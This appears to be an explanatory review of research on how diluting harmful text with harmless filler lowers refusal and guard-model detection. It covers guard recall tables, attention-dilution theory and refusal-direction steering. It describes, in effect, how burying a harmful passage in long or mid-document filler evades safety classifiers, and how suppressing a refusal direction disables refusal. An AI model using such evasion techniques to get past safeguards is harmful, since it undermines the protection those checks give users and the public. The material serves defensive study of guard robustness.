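# How the proportion of harmful content in an input affects whether a language model refuses

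## What it means for refusal to depend on proportion

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train most publicly used models to decline some requests, such as a request for help building a weapon. Whether a model declines depends mainly on what the input contains, but in many experiments it also depends on how much harmless text surrounds the harmful passage.

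Suppose one user asks a model to translate a 100-word passage on how to make a weapon into French, and another asks for a French translation of a 10,000-word report on the history of a mine that contains the same passage. There seems to be no reason to treat the passage differently, since both translations would provide the same 100 words. The model has good reason to translate the rest of the report without the passage, because the second user may never have noticed it and refusing the whole request would withhold 9,900 harmless words. But that is hardly a reason to translate the passage as well. If the second user only wants to know when the mine opened, refusing would be a mistake, because the answer would contain nothing from the passage.

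*Refusal* means a response in which a model declines all or part of a request because it treats the request or its content as harmful. A translation that leaves out the weapon passage for that reason is a partial refusal. *Over-refusal* is refusal of a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. Many services also run a *guard model*, a separate classifier that labels a prompt or response safe or unsafe but does not reply to the user. Meta's Llama Guard series is a common example.

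Models read text as *tokens*, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) defines as atomic units such as words or pieces of words. A model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) used one model with a window of about 8,000 tokens and two with windows of about 32,000.

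The usual measure for detectors is *unsafe recall*, the fraction of truly unsafe items that the detector labels unsafe. A detector that catches 80 of 100 unsafe prompts has an unsafe recall of 80%. A detector that labels everything unsafe scores 100%, so unsafe recall should be reported with either safe recall (the fraction of safe items labelled safe) or precision (the fraction of items labelled unsafe that are truly unsafe).

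Refusal rates have the same weakness, and Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, deal with it by borrowing signal detection theory from psychology. Let H be the fraction of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the fraction of safe requests that it refuses. The function z turns a fraction into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

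d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

d′ measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, and c measures reluctance to refuse. A model that refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A model that refuses 98% of unsafe requests and 50% of safe ones also has a d′ of about 2, but its c is about −1, so it refuses more unsafe requests only because it is more willing to refuse any request.

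Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. Every model refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. The effect on d′, which measures how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, was much smaller and varied from model to model. Three of the models saw only 28 to 30 requests each, so their individual scores are rough. The same distinction matters for proportion. If a model refuses fewer harmful inputs when more harmless text surrounds the harmful content, it may be getting worse at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones, or it may be refusing long inputs less often, whether or not they are harmful. Distinguishing these explanations requires also testing the model on harmless inputs of the same length.

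### Count, length and share

Let h be the amount of harmful text in an input (the *harmful count*) and b the amount of harmless text. The length and the *harmful share* follow:

L = h + b

s = h / L

Two equations relate the four quantities, so only two of them can vary freely. An input with 100 harmful words out of 1,000 has a harmful share of 10%. An input with 1,000 harmful words out of 10,000 has the same share, although it has ten times as many harmful words. An input with 100 harmful words out of 10,000 has the same harmful word count as the first and the same length as the second, but its share is 1%.

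Changing the share of harmful content (s) means changing the harmful count (h), the input's length (L), or both. Because log s = log h − log L, an analysis that tries to estimate separate effects for all three logarithms has no unique solution. The question of whether refusal depends on the share is therefore incomplete until someone specifies what stays constant.

The harmful share of an input falls more slowly as more harmless text is added. With 100 harmful words, the first 100 harmless words cut the share from 100% to 50%, but cutting it from 10% to 1% takes another 9,000. This is one reason to double the input length from one test to the next, as *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) does in testing guard models on inputs from 256 to 32,768 words.

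The proportion also depends on the unit used. Researchers measure harmful content in words, tokens, sentences or whole passages, and one harmful sentence in ten may contain far more or far less than a tenth of the words. Ghorbanpour and Fraser chose sentences for part of their work because a token count varies with the wording and with the software that splits the text.

### Three ways to run the experiment

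One design fixes the input's length and varies the harmful share, so the amount of harmful content rises with the share. Ghorbanpour and Fraser filled prompts of a set size with harmful and harmless sentences, with the harmful share ranging from 5% to 50%. In a 1,500-token prompt, that takes the harmful part from 75 tokens to 750, or from two or three of their sentences to about 25. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built inputs from ten pieces of about 100 tokens each. They raised the share by repeating the same harmful piece, so a higher share also meant more repetition. At a share of 30%, an input opened with that piece three times, followed by seven harmless pieces.

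Another design keeps the harmful text as it is and adds *filler*, which is harmless text unrelated to the request. The resulting fall in the harmful text's share of the input is called *dilution*. Ghorbanpour and Fraser turned to this design because the harm ratio "mixes two factors". They describe it as isolating dilution cleanly, but it does not do so entirely, because the input also gets longer. If long inputs are hard for a model whatever they contain, this design will show a drop that the change in share did not cause.

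The remaining design fills the input with copies of the harmful passage, so the harmful share stays at 100% while the number of copies and the length rise together. Chen and colleagues ran it alongside a filler version at matching lengths. Comparing the two at the same length controls for length, but not for count. At 10,000 words, the copied input contains more harmful passages than the filler input as well as a larger harmful share. Repeated copies are also an unusual input for a chat model. In the copying experiment of Chu and colleagues, some models' responses expressed confusion and asked the user to stop repeating the text.

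Each design gives a different pattern depending on what really drives the reaction. The table assumes a single cause at a time.

| Design | Stays the same | Changes | Detection if only share matters | If only count matters | If only length matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, rising share | L | h, b, s | rises | rises | flat |
| Fixed harm, added filler | h | b, L, s | falls | flat | falls |
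| Copies of the harmful passage | s (at 100%) | h, L | flat | rises | falls |

When total length is fixed, adding harmful passages raises both their count and their share of the input, so the test can't separate the two effects. Adding harmless filler has the same problem with length, which increases as the share falls. Repeating the whole input keeps the share constant, and share, count and length each predict a different result. The result can still be ambiguous, though, if more than one of them affects refusal. If the refusal rate stays flat, it may be that neither count nor length matters, or that the extra copies help detection about as much as the extra length hurts it. A firm conclusion needs at least two of these designs, tested on the same model with the same harmful passages.

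The effect of proportion can also be confused with the effect of position. Only filler placed after a harmful passage moves it away from the end of the input, where the model begins its reply. Chen and colleagues therefore put the passage at five different depths. Chu and colleagues always put the harmful pieces first when they varied the proportion of harmful content, and tested position separately.

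### What the harmful text is doing there

None of these quantities measures how the harmful text relates to the user's request, but the right response depends on that relationship at least as much as on any quantity.

The harmful text may be the request itself. Chu and colleagues define a harmful task as one whose intent is harmful regardless of what material the user supplies. Surrounding such a request with small talk or a long article doesn't change what the user is asking for.

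Harmful content may instead be material for the model to work on, as when a user asks for a translation, summary or polish of a text that happens to contain weapon instructions. The task itself is harmless, so whether a response could do harm depends largely on how much of the harmful content it reproduces. A translation passes the instructions on, whereas a moderator who asks whether a post breaks the rules gets back only a verdict. One group of system prompts in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study covers this kind of work by telling the model to classify or transform harmful text without following it.

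A bystander passage is part of the input but irrelevant to the task. If the user asks when the mine opened, the weapon passage is a bystander. Software that fetches documents automatically can include such passages without anyone intending it.

Finally, harmful text can serve as a *demonstration*, an earlier question and answer placed in the prompt, from which the model may infer how to behave. A harmful answer there matters more as an example the model may follow than for the information it contains.

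The 2025 *Model Spec* gives quoted text and tool outputs no authority by default, so a model should not obey instructions in them. (OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026, as its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains.) Such a rule helps with commands planted in a document, but it does little for the mine report, because a model can translate the weapon passage without following any instructions in it.

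Guard models mostly don't make such distinctions. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, a guard model receives a prompt, or a prompt with its response, and returns one label for the whole input. It cannot mark a passage as harmful but irrelevant. This makes its output easier to score than a chat model's, but in the bystander case it is harder to decide whether the label is correct.

### Noticing harm and acting on it

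When a model translates the weapon passage, its processing may not have marked the passage as harmful, or it may have done so without triggering a refusal. The user sees the same French text in both cases, but the remedies differ. If a smaller share of harmful content makes refusal less likely, it would have to disrupt the marking in the first case and the link between marking and refusal in the second.

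Telling a model to check for harm first can help show whether it recognises harm that it would otherwise not refuse. Chu and colleagues asked models to translate 94 hateful passages, with and without an instruction to run a safety check beforehand. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a harmful translation every time without the instruction and 28% of the time with it. For five other models, the rate with the check was below 5%. The models' safety verdicts also matched their actions in more than 93% of cases. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise the harm but do not always use that ability. That may well be right, but all 94 passages were harmful, so the experiment measures how often models refuse harmful inputs (H) but not how often they refuse harmless ones (F). The instruction could also make a model more likely to refuse anything, which is the main effect that Gupta and Tanwisuth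 found for system prompts.

Researchers can also study a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at two places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model went on to comply. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues then shifted the activations and asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm. For harmless prompts, a shift along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "no" to "yes", while a shift along the refusal direction generally did not.

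*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar split using a different method. It compares 18 base models, trained mainly to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. A simple classifier applied to the base models' activations could already separate harmful from harmless prompts, and further training did not systematically improve this separation. In all 18 pairs, however, further training strengthened a later step of the computation that pushes the output towards words of refusal.

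These results seem to conflict with those of Chu and colleagues, in which detecting the harmful content seemed to be the weak point. The difference may arise because Zhao and colleagues and Weng and colleagues studied harmful requests, while Chu and colleagues studied harmful material inside a harmless request. A model could be good at identifying what the user wants but much worse at identifying what is deep inside a long attachment.

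The way models are trained gives some reason to expect that. Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on example replies, by reinforcement learning from human feedback (people compare replies, and training favours the kind they prefer), by rewarding it according to written rules, and by attacking it to find gaps. Chu and colleagues read 500 samples from a large public dataset of such feedback and found none that resembled a translation task.

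In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in each of 13 open chat models a single direction in the activations that governed refusal. Suppressing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

Work from 2026 found that a single refusal direction is too simple an account. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived 11 directions, many of them well apart, from different kinds of refusal and related non-compliance, such as declining for lack of information. Strengthening any of them had much the same effect on how often a model refused, and the choice of direction mostly affected how the refusals were worded. They tested three small models,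 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that steering against the single direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, but that harmless requests the model wrongly refused had similar values along that direction to requests it answered.

A signal that varies in strength could plausibly weaken as the share of harmless text grows, and refusal would then depend on the proportion of harmful text. The experiments by Arditi and colleagues and by Joad and colleagues don't test this guess. Both teams found their directions by contrasting prompts that call for refusal with prompts that don't, and neither varied how much of a prompt was harmful.

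## One harmful passage in a growing amount of harmless text

For *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues took user prompts and chat-model responses that 17 existing safety datasets had labelled safe or unsafe, placed each one in text from English Wikipedia, and checked whether a guard model still returned the original label. The inputs came in eight lengths, doubling from 256 words to 32,768 (roughly a hundred-page book), and the passage sat at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. Each length had 1,100 harmful and 800 harmless passages, each appearing once among random articles and once among articles on a similar topic.

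To keep harmful material out of the filler, Chen and colleagues ran every chunk of Wikipedia text through some of the guards they were testing and discarded any chunk that at least one guard labelled unsafe. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also selects for text that these guards readily label safe, so the filler may bias verdicts towards "safe" more than an ordinary document would.

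They tested 13 guard models, two of them in both strict and loose settings, for a total of 15 configurations. The table shows eight of these and the mean of all 15. The middle columns show unsafe recall (in %) by input length in words.

| Guard | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | Safe recall, shortest → longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 | 81.1 → 79.9 |
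| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 | 67.2 → 77.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 | 84.8 → 95.3 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 | 92.1 → 85.0 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 92.1 → 98.3 |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 55.5 | 25.1 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 92.6 → 98.6 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.8 → 100.0 |
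| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 83.8 → 56.9 |
| Mean of all 15 | 73.1 | 60.8 | 43.8 | 31.2 | 23.0 | 86.7 → 88.0 |

Mean unsafe recall fell by 50 points, while mean safe recall barely changed. (Chen and colleagues report a 1.3-point loss in safe recall, but their rows average to a 1.3-point gain.) The effect varied widely between guards. At 4,096 words, PolyGuard still caught 87% of the harmful passages and WildGuard caught 14%, although the two had started within six points of each other and received the same inputs.

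Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic, which is true of the mean but not of every model. NemotronGuardV2's detection rate recovered from 17.1% at 4,096 words to 25.1% at 32,768, and with 2,200 harmful inputs at each length, that rise is too large to be chance. At 4,096 words it also flagged 18.8% of harmless inputs, so it was doing no better than guessing and had little room to decline further. NemotronGuardV3 and LlamaGuard4 also scored slightly higher at 32,768 words than at 16,384, by 2.8 and 0.3 points, though the 0.3-point rise could easily be noise.

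Some of the very low scores have causes other than missed harm. ShieldGemma builds on Gemma 2, whose context window of 8,192 tokens, according to *Gemma 2* (2024), is too short for 16,384 words. However, its recall had already dropped to 6.7% at 4,096 words, which do fit. At the longest length, the scoring program could not read 40% of WildGuard's outputs and 36% of NemotronGuardV3's. Chen and colleagues scored unreadable outputs as wrong whichever answer was correct, so these failures lower both recalls. A service that blocked anything with an unreadable verdict would miss less harm than these rows suggest, but would block many more harmless documents.

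### Worse discrimination, or more reluctance?

Safe recall rose by between 2.6 and 16.7 points in 11 configurations and fell in the other four, so its mean stayed flat. The four where it fell were also the ones that produced a noticeable number of unreadable outputs. The other 11 guards became more inclined to call anything safe as the input grew. The measures d′ and c can distinguish this shift from a reduced ability to tell safe inputs from harmful ones.

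Qwen3Guard-Gen in its strict setting suits the calculation because none of its outputs at the longest length were unreadable. At 256 words it flagged 87.9% of harmful inputs and 15.3% of harmless ones, for a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of about −0.1. At 32,768 words it flagged 33.5% and 4.8%, for a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about 1. Recall would have fallen to about 76% if only d′ had changed, and to about 52% if only c had changed. If the two measures fit this guard, more of the loss therefore comes from its higher threshold for flagging than from its weaker ability to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones.

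A developer can offset the rise in c by lowering the guard's threshold, but returning c to its old value would make the guard flag about 29% of the long harmless inputs, nearly twice its rate on short ones. LlamaGuard3 follows the same pattern, with its d′ falling from 1.8 to about 1 and its c rising from 0.5 to 1.6.

### Same share, different verdict

The position of a harmful passage strongly affects recall, even when the passage's share of the input and the input's length stay the same. For harmful prompts in inputs of 256 words, mean recall was about 7 points higher when the passage was at either end than when it was in the middle. At 16,384 words the difference was 31 points. For harmful responses the difference grew from almost nothing to 18 points, and only placement at the beginning helped. Chen and colleagues suggest that guards reading a prompt rely on both ends of the user's turn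 to find the instruction, while guards reading a response rely mainly on its opening. At 32,768 words much of the advantage of the last position disappeared, with recall for prompts placed there dropping from 55.5% to 31.3%.

The topic of the filler had a smaller effect. At every length, recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher when the surrounding articles resembled the harmful passage than when they were random. Chen and colleagues call this priming, meaning that filler on a related topic keeps the guard's internal signal of risk active. Alternatively, articles on a topic such as explosives may make a guard more likely to flag an input, whatever else it contains. Comparing safe recall for the two kinds of filler would help distinguish these explanations.

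A rule that depended only on the harmful share would predict no difference in either comparison.

### Filler against copies

To separate share from length, Chen and colleagues compared these results with those for inputs made up entirely of copies of the harmful passage. With filler, recall fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768. With copies, it fell from 85.4% to 67.5%. (The filler figures differ from the means in the table because they leave out the two loose settings.)

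Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution is the dominant cause and attribute the 17.9-point drop with copies to length. If so, dilution accounts for the other 33 points of the 51-point drop, or about two thirds.

But copying also increases the number of harmful passages, and the subtraction is valid only if that increase has no effect of its own. A copied input contains a 100-word passage about two and a half times at 256 words and about 328 times at 32,768. If the extra copies make harm easier to detect, they hide part of the effect of length, so length accounts for more than 17.9 points and dilution for less than 33. If they instead make the input so strange that the guard makes more mistakes, length accounts for less than 17.9 points and dilution for more than 33.

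In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) found that repeating a prompt can improve accuracy. They gave seven chat models each prompt twice. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never fell significantly. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not improve it. Repetition likely helps because these models process text from left to right, so a token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In the second copy, every token can draw on the whole of the first. Copying a passage therefore does more than add length, although Leviathan and colleagues tested two or three copies on ordinary questions, not hundreds on a harm classifier. The results in *LongGuard* are consistent with this, since the copied inputs were already 9.4 points ahead at 256 words, where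 a short passage fits in several times.

The copies don't act as separate chances to detect the harmful passage. If a guard caught each copy independently 25% of the time, ten copies would raise recall to 94%, and 328 would raise it to almost 100%. Measured recall was 67.5%. Either copies stop helping after the first few, or the input's length lowers recall enough to cancel much of what they add. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so two thirds is a rough estimate of the part due to dilution, and more likely too high than too low.

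In filler inputs where the harmful passage made up at least half of the words, recall was 73.7% for prompts and 83.5% for responses. Where it made up less than 0.5%, recall was 31.7% and 33.6%. But the inputs in this lowest group are also long, because a 100-word passage falls below 0.5% only in an input of more than 20,000 words, and even a ten-word passage needs more than 2,000. This comparison therefore can't separate the effect of harmful share from that of length either.

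### Why softmax attention thins out

The way language models combine information also gives a theoretical reason to expect dilution. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with many *attention heads* in each layer. At each token, a head scores the relevance of every token up to that point. It then turns the scores into weights with the *softmax* function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. The head's output is the weighted average of the information stored at those tokens. Because the weights always add up to 1, each token added to the input takes some weight away from the others.

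Suppose that h harmful tokens all have the score m + d and b harmless tokens all have the score m, so that d is the score advantage of the harmful ones. The total weight on the harmful tokens is

A = h·e^(m+d) / (h·e^(m+d) + b·e^m) = h·e^d / (h·e^d + b)

The baseline m cancels. Dividing A by 1 − A gives a simpler form:

A / (1 − A) = e^d · (h / b)

A depends on the amounts of harmful and harmless text only through their ratio, h/b. Doubling both leaves A unchanged, so such a head responds to the share of text that is harmful, not to the input's length or the amount of harmful text.

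With h = 100 and d = 3, each harmful token has about 20 times the weight of a harmless one. In a 256-token input that gives the harmful tokens about 93% of the total weight. In a 32,768-token input they get about 6%. Solving for d shows what it would take to prevent this:

d = ln(b / h) + ln(A / (1 − A))

For A and h to stay constant, d has to grow with the logarithm of b, by about 0.69 each time the filler doubles.

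| Input length in tokens | A when d = 3 | d needed to keep A at 93% |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 93% | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 68% | 4.8 |
| 4,096 | 33% | 6.2 |
| 16,384 | 11% | 7.6 |
| 32,768 | 6% | 8.3 |

Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, prove the same result for two levels of score and show that it does not hold for a different function that can set small weights to exactly zero. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove a more general theorem in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. If the scores stay within fixed limits, as they always do in a model with a finite vocabulary, the weight on any single token must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of tokens n grows.

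Whether the theorem matters at realistic lengths depends on how wide those limits are in practice. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two Gemma models and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in every head. The average gap was 5.7 in one model and 5.8 in the other. The d of 8.3 in the last row of the table is larger than both averages, though a few heads could reach it, since the widest gaps were 14.8 and 32.7.

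The logarithmic rule depends on the simplification that scores take only two values, which real scores don't. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, also find that scores should be sharpened by a factor of log n, using a simplified model of attention. But Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the right factor depends on how many tokens score close to the maximum. Earlier analyses gave factors ranging from the square root of log n to the square of log n, and each can be right for some distribution of scores. Filler that resembles the harmful passage would presumably need a different factor from filler that doesn't.

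Averaging causes the same problem outside attention. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that small classifiers trained on a model's activations for short prompts worked poorly on long ones. They got better results by using the highest token score instead of an average.

### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues measured attention directly in six of the guards. They added up the attention weight from the last input token, where the guard begins its verdict, to the harmful passage, and averaged it over all heads and layers. Between 256 and 32,768 words, this weight fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guard, while the weight on the filler rose.

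The direction is as predicted, but the measured drops are smaller than the sixteenfold drop the formula gives with d = 3. Values of d between about 4.4 and 5.1 give drops of the measured size. Those values are not reliable estimates of the guards' actual score advantage, because heads differ, and at long lengths the average across heads comes mostly from those with the largest advantage, which lose the least. The passages also varied in length, and the guard's own instructions and formatting take a lot of weight that the formula leaves out.

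In the copied inputs, the weight on the harmful passage was higher at 32,768 words than at 256. Chen and colleagues take this as confirmation that length doesn't draw attention away by itself, but more copies were almost certain to attract more of the weight, because everything except the guard's instructions was a copy of the passage.

A guard's *margin* is its output score for "unsafe" minus its output score for "safe". With filler, the average margin shrank in all six guards, and in several of them a substantial share of the margins fell below zero, which flips the verdict from unsafe to safe. With copies, the margins didn't shift systematically. This supports dilution as the explanation, at least for these six guards. It also suggests that much of the 17.9-point drop with copies came from other guards, perhaps those whose context windows were too small for the input.

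Chen and colleagues then tested whether attention, margin and recall are correlated after accounting for length. They had 48 data points, one for each of the six guards at each of the eight lengths. A *partial correlation* is the correlation that remains between two quantities after removing the part of each that a third quantity, here the logarithm of length, can predict.

| Link | Correlation | After removing length |
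|---|---|---|
| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

They describe this as consistency with the proposed chain and not as proof of cause, which is fair. I̶t may be weaker still.

The margin nearly determines the verdict, so a strong link between the second pair is unsurprising. For attention, much of the variation that remains after controlling for length is between guards. The partial correlation therefore mostly reflects that guards with more attention on the passage also have higher recall, which does not establish that a given guard's recall falls because its attention does.

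In each guard, the top 5% of heads account for 28% to 52% of the attention on the harmful passage. Chen and colleagues found largely the same heads in the general models that developers had trained to make the guards, with more of the attention concentrated in them after training. Their intervention is better evidence. They multiplied the attention weight on the harmful passage in the most selective 5% of heads, rescaling so that the weights still added up to 1. Recall rose by 1.5 points when they doubled the weight, 3.8 when they quadrupled it and 6.4 when they multiplied it by eight. The same change in randomly chosen heads did not help.

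So attention in these heads does affect the verdict, but the effect is modest. An eightfold boost more than reverses a three- to fivefold drop, yet it recovered only a small part of the lost recall. The test changed one token's attention in one head out of twenty, and information about the passage can also reach the verdict through other heads and through the tokens in between. (Chen and colleagues base one of their two repairs on sharpening these heads.)

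A blunter intervention raised recall much more. For inputs of 8,192 words and up, the researchers blocked access to everything except the harmful passage and the guard's own instructions, and recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left an equal amount of random filler visible instead of the passage, recall fell to 24.0%. This control can't establish their claim that the gain comes from keeping the evidence rather than shortening the input, because a guard can't detect a passage it doesn't receive. Showing the passage alone removes the filler and shortens the input at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated. The test does show that the guards can recognise most of these passages and that the surrounding text interferes with detection. The 24.0% is also odd, because the guards were flagging inputs whose harmful passage they couldn't access.

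A study outside safety comes closer to separating the effect of competition from that of length. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a small model to name the one document in its input that answers a question. They restarted the position numbering at each document, so adding documents increased the competition without moving the right one further away. As the collection grew from 500 documents to 10,000 (about a million tokens), accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%, and the right document's share of the attention output in one late layer fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The output as a whole shrank by only about a third, so text from the wrong documents had replaced text from the right one.

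With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still ranked the right one first for 33% of questions, while the model named it for 19%. Gollapudi and colleagues then multiplied the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, much as the formula for d suggests. This raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to more than 16%. A conventional search model, which avoids this dilution by encoding each document separately, reached 20.2%, so dilution seems to explain most of the gap between the two models. The conventional model's own drop from 95.5% must have another cause, presumably that a larger collection contains more documents that look right.

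### Other filler and other guards

People don't usually surround a harmful prompt with Wikipedia articles, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on the same six guards with three other kinds of text.

| Filler | Unsafe recall at 256 words | At 2,048 | At 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real chat conversations | 68.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% |
| Program code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 49.0% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 51.0% | 38.7% |

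Recall fell by 33 to 41 points with each kind of filler. The samples are small, with about 50 harmful passages at each length, but the three kinds of filler surrounded the same passages, so the differences between rows are worth some attention. Recall was highest in code, by 12 to 15 points even in the shortest inputs, and lowest in conversation. In the formula, d would depend on the filler as well as the passage, because a harmful request looks much more like the rest of a chat than like a block of code.

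An independent study, *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller effect. It compared five guards' verdicts on 6,795 harmful questions with and without five Wikipedia passages added to each, as a search-based assistant might add them. The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. The share of harmful questions that the guards missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. As in *LongGuard*, a guard based on OpenAI's gpt-oss models did well and Llama Guard 4 did badly, changing 24% of its verdicts.

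Most of the effect appeared with the first passage. Going from one passage to ten made little difference to three of the five guards, and She and colleagues conclude that length and the number of documents are unlikely to be the main cause. Simple dilution doesn't easily explain this result. For a 20-word question, one passage of about 160 words cuts the harmful share from 100% to about 11%, and ten cut it to about 1%. Under the formula with d = 3, attention on the question falls from about 72% with one passage to 20% with ten, which should have changed more verdicts.

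The two studies may disagree less than they appear to. Ten passages total perhaps 1,600 words, and the performance of the more robust guards in *LongGuard* had also dropped little at that length. A changed verdict can also be a correction, and for Llama Guard 4 the proportion of changes that were errors rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten. The other study also marked where the question was in the prompt, whereas *LongGuard* often left the harmful passage unmarked in the middle of an article. Adding the first passage also changed the prompt format, which may have changed some verdicts by itself. Running the guards on that format without a passage would show how many.

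## Finding the harmful sentences in a mixed list

A guard model returns one label for a whole input, so a wrong label doesn't show which part the model overlooked. Ghorbanpour and Fraser instead gave chat models a numbered list of sentences, a definition of hateful, offensive or toxic language, and a short worked example, and asked for the numbers of the sentences that fitted the definition.

The sentences came from three public datasets, mostly tweets and Wikipedia comments, and averaged about 30 tokens. The models were Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 billion each. Harmful sentences made up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of a list. Lists were 600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 tokens long, and Qwen and Mistral also received lists of 15,000 and 30,000 tokens. The harmful sentences were either spread throughout the list or all in its first, middle or last third. Each setting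 had 128 trials, each with a different random draw of sentences.

### Why precision rises by itself

Each model also judged the sentences one at a time, answering yes or no. The harmful share can't influence a model that receives only one sentence, so these results show how the share affects the scores when behaviour stays the same. The table gives percentages. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of harmless sentences that a model flagged, calculated here from its recall and the share of all sentences it flagged.

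| Dataset (harmful share) | Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Precision at a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (38%) | Llama | 89 | 60 | 48 | 61 |
| | Qwen | 71 | 31 | 59 | 72 |
| | Mistral | 90 | 58 | 49 | 62 |
| Offensive language (33%) | Llama | 89 | 58 | 43 | 60 |
| | Qwen | 77 | 32 | 55 | 70 |
| | Mistral | 84 | 46 | 48 | 64 |
| Toxic comments (11%) | Llama | 98 | 30 | 28 | 76 |
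| | Qwen | 94 | 13 | 47 | 88 |
| | Mistral | 97 | 30 | 29 | 77 |

For the last column, Ghorbanpour and Fraser removed harmless sentences until half of those left were harmful. Llama's precision on toxic comments rose from 28% to 76% because there were fewer harmless comments for it to flag. It still caught 98% of the toxic comments and still flagged 30% of the harmless ones.

With a harmful share s, recall R and false-alarm rate F,

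precision = sR / (sR + (1 − s)F)

A detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has a precision of 30% when 5% of the sentences are harmful and 89% when half of them are. A rise in precision as the harmful share grows is therefore no evidence that the model reacts to that share. Recall is more informative because it is calculated only from the harmful sentences, so adding or removing harmless ones changes it only if the model's behaviour changes.

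Recall depends on which harmful sentences are in the test. Qwen caught 71% of the hate speech in the full dataset but 79% in the version with equal numbers of harmful and harmless sentences. Removing harmless sentences can't cause that difference, so the likely reason is that the two versions have different mixes of explicit hate speech and implicit hate speech, which relies on insinuation instead of slurs or open abuse. Qwen caught 89% of the explicit hate speech and 69% of the implicit. About 87% of the hate speech in the full dataset is implicit, while an even mix of the two kinds would give a recall of 79%.

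### Changing the share and adding harmless sentences

Ghorbanpour and Fraser first kept the length of the mixed lists constant and raised the share of harmful sentences. Recall rose for all three models on all three datasets, but stayed below recall on single sentences. They present these results in graphs without a table of values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

They then fixed the number of harmful sentences, at values between 10 and 100, and added harmless ones, for totals of 20 to 200. Both recall and precision fell. The fall in precision is weak evidence of a change in behaviour, because the detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would have 89% precision with ten harmful sentences in a list of 20, but only 30% with ten in a list of 200. The fall in recall reflects a change in behaviour, and is in the same direction as the results for guard models.

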